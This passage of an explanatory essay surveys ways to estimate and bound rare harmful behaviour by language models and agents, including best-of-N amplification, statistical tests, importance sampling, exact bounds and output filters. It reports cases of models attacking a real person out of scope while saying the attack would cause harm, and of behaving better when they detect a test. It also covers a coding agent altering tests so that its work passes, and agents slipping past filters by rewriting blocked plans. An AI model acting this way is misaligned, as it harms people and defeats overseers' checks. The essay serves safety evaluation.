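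With about four added facts, the model began to say more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 facts, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

The same model can therefore be very likely to say that an action would harm someone when asked, but much less likely to avoid that action while working. A designer cannot estimate how often a model will take an action by asking it what it would do. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would cause harm, although for some of them the gap between answers and behavior depended on how the researchers worded the question. Depending on the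 model, 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack included any reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a person who uses such assistants would have the same file.

The replays started from a run that had already gone wrong, so the 100% is the chance of attacking given that history. The overall rate also depends on how often a run gets that far. If one run in 43 did, the overall rate would be about 2%. The replays also don't show what effect the same facts would have had at the beginning, before the model had formed a plan. Järviniemi and colleagues designed the edits to imitate information found earlier in the run, but it is odd for a summary to combine a description of a nearly finished attack with a statement that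 the target is real, and in at least one replay the model reasoned about the contradictions. They also note that operators would usually state the limits of a task in the main instructions, which might have more effect than a line in a summary.

If signs of a test make a model behave better, the rate of bad behaviour measured in a simulation can be lower than the rate in real use. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, did not attack in any replay, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often identified the situation as a possible test. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it identified the simulation too often.

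### Questions gained and lost in training

Further training changes the probabilities in every context, including those no trainer examined. The best measurements are of a desired behaviour, giving correct answers to questions that a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, a program marks them, and training makes answers like those that passed more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or mainly makes it more reliable at what it could already do.

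Wu and colleagues approach the question through empirical support. For a model $p$ that writes $n$ answers to each question, this is

$$\hat{A}_n(p) = \{\, x : \text{at least one of the } n \text{ answers to question } x \text{ passes} \,\}.$$

The set tends to grow with $n$, because more attempts are more likely to include rare successes. Comparing the sets before and after training shows which questions the model gained and which it lost, changes that average accuracy can hide. In most of these comparisons, each model had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark. The comparison for OLMo-2 used 256 attempts per question and covered only mathematics.

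| Trained model | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

After training, every model could no longer solve some questions, and these outnumbered the ones it could newly solve. Most of the benefit came on questions that both versions could solve. On the hard graph-colouring puzzles, for example, training raised single-attempt accuracy eightfold, but the original model caught up with enough attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the original overtook the trained model. An earlier ProRL model solved 28% in one attempt, against 4% for the original, but with 1,024 attempts the original solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

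Chance accounts for some of the turnover. If a question's success rate is exactly $1/n$ both before and after training, the question will look newly gained 23% of the time and newly lost another 23%. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and 48 gains against 175 losses is far too uneven to be explained that way.

A drop in lucky guesses may explain more of the losses. Wu and colleagues found that training made some models' final answers less varied, and a model that tries fewer answers will get fewer right by chance. But they also have evidence that this doesn't explain all the losses. On competition problems that the ProRL model no longer solved, it gave lower probability than the original model did to reasoning written by two stronger models. For one set of problems and one of those stronger models, the typical probability per token fell from 59% to 47%. The probability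 rose on problems that the ProRL model newly solved.

A question that a model no longer solves after training may still be solvable. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a chance of success as high as 0.3% per attempt. The counts show which answers a search of a given size is likely to find, and training does not change the softmax support.

### The dispute over what training adds

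These results fit the position of Yue and colleagues (2025). *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the view that this kind of training mainly sharpens a model's distribution towards solutions it could already reach. The main evidence is that trained models do better than the originals with one attempt but can do worse when both get very many attempts.

The ProRL paper argues instead that the pattern appears in specialised areas where the original model was already thoroughly trained, and that longer reinforcement learning can substantially extend a model's reasoning elsewhere. Its method includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but periodically replaces the reference with a newer version of the model under training. Resetting the reference removes any fixed limit on the total change. For example, if each stage could make an output at most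 100 times more likely, three stages could make it up to a million times more likely.

Wu and colleagues' tests give the ProRL developers some support. On three kinds of puzzle, including another set of graph-colouring problems, a ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tried. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics. So it is too strong to claim that training never enables a model to solve new problems within a few thousand attempts. But the same model lost 113 questions outside mathematics, so longer training did not produce a net gain there.

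Part of the narrowing comes from the training recipe. Plyusov and colleagues studied group-based methods, which draw $N$ answers to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all the answers pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from that question. Let $\mu$ be the probability of a correct answer and $\tau$ the probability of some rare kind of correct answer. The chance that the model learns from a group which contains no example of the rare kind is

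$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N.$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this probability is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and below 1% for groups of 512. Very small groups often give no training signal, and very large ones usually include the rare answer. Moderate-sized groups, which are common because sampling takes a lot of compute, tend to reinforce the usual answers and miss the rare one. Because probabilities must add up to one, the rare answer can then become less likely even as correct answers become more likely overall.

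Plyusov and colleagues proposed giving less weight to questions that the model already answers well. On Qwen2.5-7B, with groups of 8, this raised average pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% for the standard method, and by 3 to 4 points for two variants, without extra computation. Wu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on example solutions instead. On the Minerva benchmark, this training scored lower than reinforcement learning with one attempt (36% against 41%) but higher with 256 attempts (67% against 55%). Neither result settles whether training can create abilities from nothing, but both suggest that the net losses come from current methods and are not inevitable.

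### Training on what a search selects

The same process can make unwanted behaviour more common. The coding agent that alters the tests in 1% of all its runs does so in 9% of its passing runs, because only a tenth of its honest attempts pass. If training rewards every pass equally and preserves those proportions, an agent that learns to pass nearly every time will alter the tests in about 9% of runs, and any later best-of-N search will start from that rate.

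Repeated rounds of selection and training can shift the probabilities much further, because their effects multiply, as they do when a tree search selects at every step. If developers run best-of-100 and train the model to reproduce the results exactly, each sample in the next round is already the best of 100, so choosing the best of 100 again is equivalent to best-of-10,000. A third round makes it equivalent to best-of-1,000,000, although each round draws only 100 samples per question. If an evaluator always prefers a behaviour with a base rate of one in a million, three rounds could raise that rate to 63%.

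Training on a limited number of samples provides some protection. In the first round, the behaviour would appear on only about one question in 10,000, so a training set of 1,000 questions would have about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Without an example, the model could not learn the behaviour directly. The behaviour could still become more likely indirectly, because the same weights determine the model's response to every question, and training on one kind of shortcut may encourage another.

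Training can make unwanted behaviour less likely in the same way. In an assessment of Claude's cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that the biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5 had decreased across its successive production models. The company could not find a single root cause but suspected that newer training environments explained the improvement. Its audits before release had not revealed a problem this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking task that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

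## Safety claims that probabilities can support, and how to test them

A developer who says that a coding agent will not delete a customer's data could mean that the agent cannot do so, that the probability of deletion is below a stated number, or only that tests gave no sign of a higher probability. These claims need different evidence, and search weakens some of them much more than others.

| Claim | Evidence required | Effect of a larger search |
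|---|---|---|
| The system cannot do X | Inspection of a mask, permission or other rule that blocks every route to X | None, if the rule applies in every context |
| The probability of X is below $r$ | A calculation or proof that accounts for all possible outputs | The limit can grow by a factor of $N$ for best-of-$N$, or $k^D$ for tree search |
| Tests indicate, with 95% confidence, that the probability of X is below $r$ | Enough independent runs under realistic conditions, and a reliable way to detect X | The limit can grow by the same factors, and the search may reach contexts that the tests missed |

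If the agent has no password for the customer's database and no way to get one, it cannot log in and delete the data, however large the search. The evidence for this claim comes from checking the permissions, and sampling would not add to it.

The weak point is the definition of X. Someone has to turn "do not cheat on the tests" into a rule that a program can enforce, and making the test files read-only still allows code that special-cases the tests. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that formal rules translated automatically from ordinary language usually have correct grammar but often have the wrong meaning. A valid proof can then show that the system follows a rule nobody intended.

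### A target of one in a million

Suppose the developer wants the agent to cause serious harm in at most one run in a million. This target is reasonable given how heavily language models are used. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with probability $10^{-6}$ per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

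If the agent uses best-of-1,000, the ceiling $Np$ guarantees the target only when the base rate $p$ is at most $10^{-9}$. The developer could test for this by drawing $n$ outputs and checking that none are harmful. A behaviour with base rate $p$ appears at least once in $3/p$ samples about 95% of the time, so finding no harmful outputs in $n$ samples supports an upper limit of $3/n$ on the base rate with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of $10^{-9}$ therefore takes about 3 billion samples with no harmful outputs.

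*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard two-sided method. With no failures in $n$ samples, the interval's upper limit is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error. At $\alpha = 0.05$ this is about $3.7/n$, so the requirement for a bound of one in a billion rises to about 3.7 billion samples.

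A model can meet the target and still fail this test. If its true rate is exactly $10^{-9}$, 3 billion samples will include at least one failure 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of no failures, the model needs a rate of about $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$, nearly 30 times lower than the target. A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 billion samples.

For a tree search with 10 candidates at each of 20 steps, the worst-case factor is $10^{20}$. The base rate would have to be below $10^{-26}$, and supporting that claim would require $3 \times 10^{26}$ clean samples. At a billion samples per second, collecting them would take almost 10 billion years.

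The worst case covers harmful plans of any form. If the harm always requires one recognisable step, such as a command that deletes a database, the developer can limit the probability of that step instead. The search makes 200 proposals. If each has on average at most a $5 \times 10^{-9}$ chance of being such a command, the chance that a run proposes one is at most one in a million. About 600 million sampled proposals without such a command would support this, but they must come from the contexts that the search reaches. These depend partly on the evaluator, so the developer has to run the search to sample from them.

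### Testing the whole system

The developer can instead run the complete search, with its evaluator, tools and scaffold, and count the harmful results. This measures the rate of harmful results directly, so the developer doesn't need to allow for a factor of $N$ or $k^D$. Three million runs with no harmful results support an upper limit of one in a million on that rate.

That means 600 million proposals for the tree search, which takes a lot of compute but is possible, and 3 billion samples for best-of-1,000, the same number as before. The full test is still more informative, because a harmful candidate that the evaluator rejects doesn't count as a failure. So a system can pass even if its proposer's base rate is well above $10^{-9}$.

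Most tests are far smaller than this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failures, the upper limit they support on the failure rate is still 0.3%.

A full test applies only to the configuration the developer ran. If an operator later changes best-of-1,000 to best-of-10,000 with the same evaluator, the rate can rise to as much as ten times its old value, because the new search is equivalent to running the old one ten times and choosing the best result. Replacing the evaluator or deepening a tree search can raise the rate by much more.

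The developer also has to recognise the failures. Nobody can read 3 million transcripts, so a program has to flag suspicious ones. If the program catches only half of the harmful runs, a clean result supports a limit of $6/n$ instead of $3/n$. If it wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, people will have 3,000 false alarms to review.

The 95% confidence figure covers only chance variation among independent runs. Runs that share a network or stored files may influence each other, as the agents on the message board did. An agent may also behave better when it recognizes a test, and real users may bring tasks the developer never tried. More runs under the same conditions would not reveal any of these problems.

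### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A small test can yield more information if it measures each query's probability of producing a failure. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability, which is the base rate with that query as the context. They estimate how large it is among the riskiest one in 100 queries, the riskiest one in 1,000 and so on, then extrapolate to rarer queries.

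Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-s}$$

when $n$ is large. The constants $C$ and $s$ come from fitting a straight line, on suitable logarithmic scales, to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

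| Riskiest query among | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

With each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by a third. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably have found no failures, but the trend suggests that failures would be a serious problem at 100,000 queries.

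Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used Anthropic models from 2024 and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without sampling. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

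To allow for other wordings, Jones and colleagues also sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku in a smaller experiment and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often some system prompt would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question, but a model may act differently in an open-ended task.

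The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption. An agent's progress through a run also breaks it, because the "query" at step 15 is everything that has happened in the run so far. A developer could collect contexts from late in a run and forecast from them, but would have to repeat this after any change to the search. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, and larger extrapolations assume that the trend continues.

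### Making a rare event common

Importance sampling is a way to estimate a very small probability without waiting for the event to occur naturally. The tester samples from an altered distribution $q$, in which the event is common, and corrects for the alteration:

$$p(B \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\frac{p(y \mid c)}{q(y \mid c)}\,\mathbf{1}[y \in B]\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y \in B]$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. If the altered model produces a particular harmful output a million times as often as the original, each appearance counts as a millionth of a failure.

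*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model as the altered distribution. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and can estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ with 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that this approach requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which may be hard to get when the behaviour is very rare. Their method instead adjusts the model's weights to increase a smooth score that indicates progress towards the event, while limiting how much the correction factors vary.

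Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some as rare as $10^{-9}$, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For one set of events rarer than $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to adjust the weights. After GPT-2's weights had been adjusted, 128 samples usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16. That is too rough to tell $10^{-9}$ from $10^{-8}$ but good enough to tell either from $10^{-6}$.

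An estimate can still be badly wrong if the altered model rarely takes one of the routes to harm. Suppose an agent can delete data by route A, with probability $10^{-9}$, or route B, with probability $10^{-6}$. The altered model takes route A half the time and route B once in 100 million samples. A thousand samples will almost certainly include about 500 cases of A and none of B. The resulting estimate will be stable and close to $10^{-9}$, which is a thousand times too low. The method is still correct on average, because about one test in 100,000 will include route B and give an estimate of 0.1, which is far too high. A developer who runs the test once is therefore unlikely to notice the error.

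*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that neither finding a failure nor failing to find one reveals its probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) looks for rare outputs by repeatedly modifying sampled text. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on events with known probabilities below about $10^{-5}$, it found none of them.

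### When nobody can find an example

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, studies a harder case, in which no search can find an input that triggers the behaviour. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Another example from ARC is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

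*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with methods that use the model's internal activations. One such method records the model's final internal vector for many random inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the combinations lead to the unwanted token. This turns 65,000 real vectors into over 4 billion artificial ones. The result is accurate only if the two parts are nearly independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

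Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested methods for estimating probabilities from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$ in models with one, two or four layers. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did best, and the activation methods also beat ordinary sampling. But only the inputs were random, and the model deterministically chose a single token. The paper acknowledges that a filter could easily block such a token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world.

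### Splitting promising runs

Other methods sample from the original model but spend more computation on partial outputs that seem likely to lead to the event. Liu and colleagues start with many partial outputs of equal weight. At intervals, they sort these into groups, copy members of the small groups and drop members of the large ones, keeping each group's total weight the same.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 partial outputs look suspicious and together carry 1% of the weight. The method replaces them with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and reduces the other 990 to 500. If 25 of the suspicious copies end in harm and nothing else does, the estimated probability of harm is $25 \times 0.00002$, or 0.05%. Three rounds of such splitting would reduce the weight of each of the most suspicious copies to two in a billion, so a thousand outputs could be enough to detect an event that rare.

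This is a tree search that records how much it has favoured each branch, so its weights can undo the resulting increase in the probability of a harmful plan. An ordinary tree search doesn't keep this record. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the method forms its groups, but poor groups make it unreliable in any one test because the method may drop the partial outputs that would have led to harm. Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activations to identify promising partial outputs.

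*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a related idea that doesn't require access to the model's internals. It breaks a rare event into a series of less severe ones. If the probability of reaching each level from the previous one is 0.1, six levels give an estimate of $10^{-6}$, and each level is common enough to sample. The method requires a score that rises gradually with severity, which may not exist for failures such as deleting a database.

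### Bounds that hold with certainty

A program can sometimes bound the probability of harm without sampling if the output is short and the context is fixed. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) builds a tree of possible outputs, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Once a partial output breaks the safety rule, the program stops extending it. Suppose finished harmless outputs account for 97% of the probability and outputs already known to break the rule account for 1%. The other 2% is unresolved, so the chance of a violation under the model's calculated probabilities is certain to be between 1% and 3%.

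Suresh and colleagues applied the method to 12 open models on four kinds of harm, with outputs capped at 16 to 48 tokens. They mainly used it to prove that a model was risky, meaning it would break the rule at least 10% of the time on a given prompt. Qwen3-4B was risky on 63 of 100 prompts that tested for leaked email addresses, but on none that tested for toxic language.

The method is much too coarse for a limit of $10^{-9}$. It stopped once less than 1% of the probability was unresolved, and the unlikely branches it discarded to save time had an average total probability of 2% to 8%. Running it for longer helps only when the model has few plausible outputs. If the model chooses evenly between two harmless tokens at each of 30 steps, it has about a billion equally likely outputs, and the method would have to check nearly all of them to reduce the unresolved probability to $10^{-9}$.

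Nazeri and colleagues use a similar tree to calculate only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful output. Their program looks for harmful outputs, guided by the model's internal activations, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The bound can refute a safety claim but cannot confirm one, because the harmful outputs the program misses could have any total probability.

Refuting a safety claim can take little compute. In one experiment, the program searched for harmful answers from Llama 3.2 3B to a question about how to rob a bank, at a temperature of 0.4. After generating only about 1,000 tokens, it had found harmful answers with a total probability of at least $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$, which would refute a developer's claim that the base rate for this question was below $10^{-9}$. Sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and established only that the rate was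 below 10%. In another experiment, the program found an unlikely opening token after which the model consistently gave a harmful answer.

### Which methods carry over to agents

None of these experiments involved an agent that uses tools over many steps, but importance sampling could extend to one. The original and altered models would run in the same environment, so the unknown probabilities of the tool results cancel in the ratio $p/q$, leaving only the probabilities of the tokens that the model writes. But the ratio is a product over all those tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the ratio after 10,000 tokens is about $10^{43}$. For a best-of-1,000 search, the ratio would also have to include the rejected candidates, because the final choice depends on all of them.

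Splitting requires the tester to copy an unfinished run along with its environment. This is easy for a coding agent in a virtual machine, because the tester can copy the files, but a tester cannot copy a live website or the person answering an agent's emails. The method also requires some early sign that a run is heading for harm.

Exact bounds are most useful for single decisions. If an agent selects a tool by writing one token, a single run of the model gives the probability of selecting the deletion tool in that context, even if it is $10^{-12}$. Averaging this probability over many contexts is far more informative than counting deletions, but it can miss a rare context where deletion is nearly certain. Suppose the probability is $10^{-12}$ in almost every context and close to 1 in one context out of 10 million. The true average is about $10^{-7}$, but a sample of a million contexts would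 miss the rare context about 90% of the time and give an average of about $10^{-12}$.

Of these methods, only full-system testing already works for any agent, but it requires too many trials to be practical for rates much below one in a million. Developers can use the other methods to look for reasons to reject a system, since one harmful plan with a calculated probability above the limit is enough to reject it.

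### Filters that promise safe outputs

A developer who cannot show that harmful outputs are rare enough may add a filter to remove them. Some filters come with a proof that seems to restore the claim that the system cannot produce harm.

In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) define the value of a partial response as the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues as usual. At each step, their filter truncates the model's distribution to the tokens that leave the value at or above a threshold $c$. They prove that the filtered model then finishes safely with probability at least $c$.

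With perfect values, the filter would do even better. A finished response has a value of either 0 or 1, so any threshold above zero would reject every harmful ending. But computing perfect values requires knowing in advance which responses are harmful and how likely the model is to write them. Einbinder and colleagues instead train a small network to estimate the value from the model's internal activations, so the proof no longer applies. They show how to get a different guarantee, which limits how often the filter interferes with responses that would have been safe anyway, but not how many harmful responses get through.

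The working version also draws only a limited number of candidate tokens at each step. If all of them fall below the threshold, it uses the one with the highest estimated value, even though the filter has rejected it. In one comparison on three datasets, the filter raised the share of responses judged harmless from 76–86% to about 93%. The other 7% or so were still judged harmful, which is far more than one in a million.

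Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, prove that a system can be safe with probability one. They assign a safety cost to each token, give each response a fixed budget, and apply an infinite penalty to any response that exceeds it. If a policy had any positive probability of exceeding the budget, its average penalty would be infinite, so a policy with a finite average penalty must stay within the budget with probability one.

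The proof assumes that such a policy exists and that the system finds the best one. The working version uses a search with a large finite penalty and a network that estimates future costs. A finite penalty cannot force a probability to zero. With a penalty of a million, a policy that exceeds its budget once in a billion responses loses only 0.001 on average, and a slight gain in helpfulness could outweigh that loss.

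In tests, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B stayed within the budget, as did 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. Even if all 3,400 test examples in the dataset were independent trials, a perfect score would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.09%. The cost model that guided the search also produced the score, so if it underestimates the harm in a response, that response would count as safe. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards to future work.

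Both proofs therefore concern what the filter labels as harmful, and any claim about actual harm depends on how often the label is wrong. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful outputs and rarely rejects harmless ones. It reduces a base rate of $10^{-6}$ to about $10^{-8}$, but best-of-1,000 can raise that to $10^{-5}$, ten times the target. If an agent keeps rewriting a blocked plan, and the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each version, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 versions will get through. A second filter with the same error rate would reduce misses to one in 10,000 only if the two filters' mistakes were independent. Filters trained on the same examples may miss the same plans.

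Filters that check an agent's actions one at a time also may not make the whole task safe. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, monitoring during a run is the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but its guarantees cover only one step or a few. In a study the survey highlights, agents carried out transactions for customers, and blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe outcome. Stopping an action can leave a task in a bad state. For example, an agent may cancel a customer's old booking, which is allowed, and then try to pay for the new one with the wrong card. If the filter correctly blocks the payment, the customer is left with no booking.
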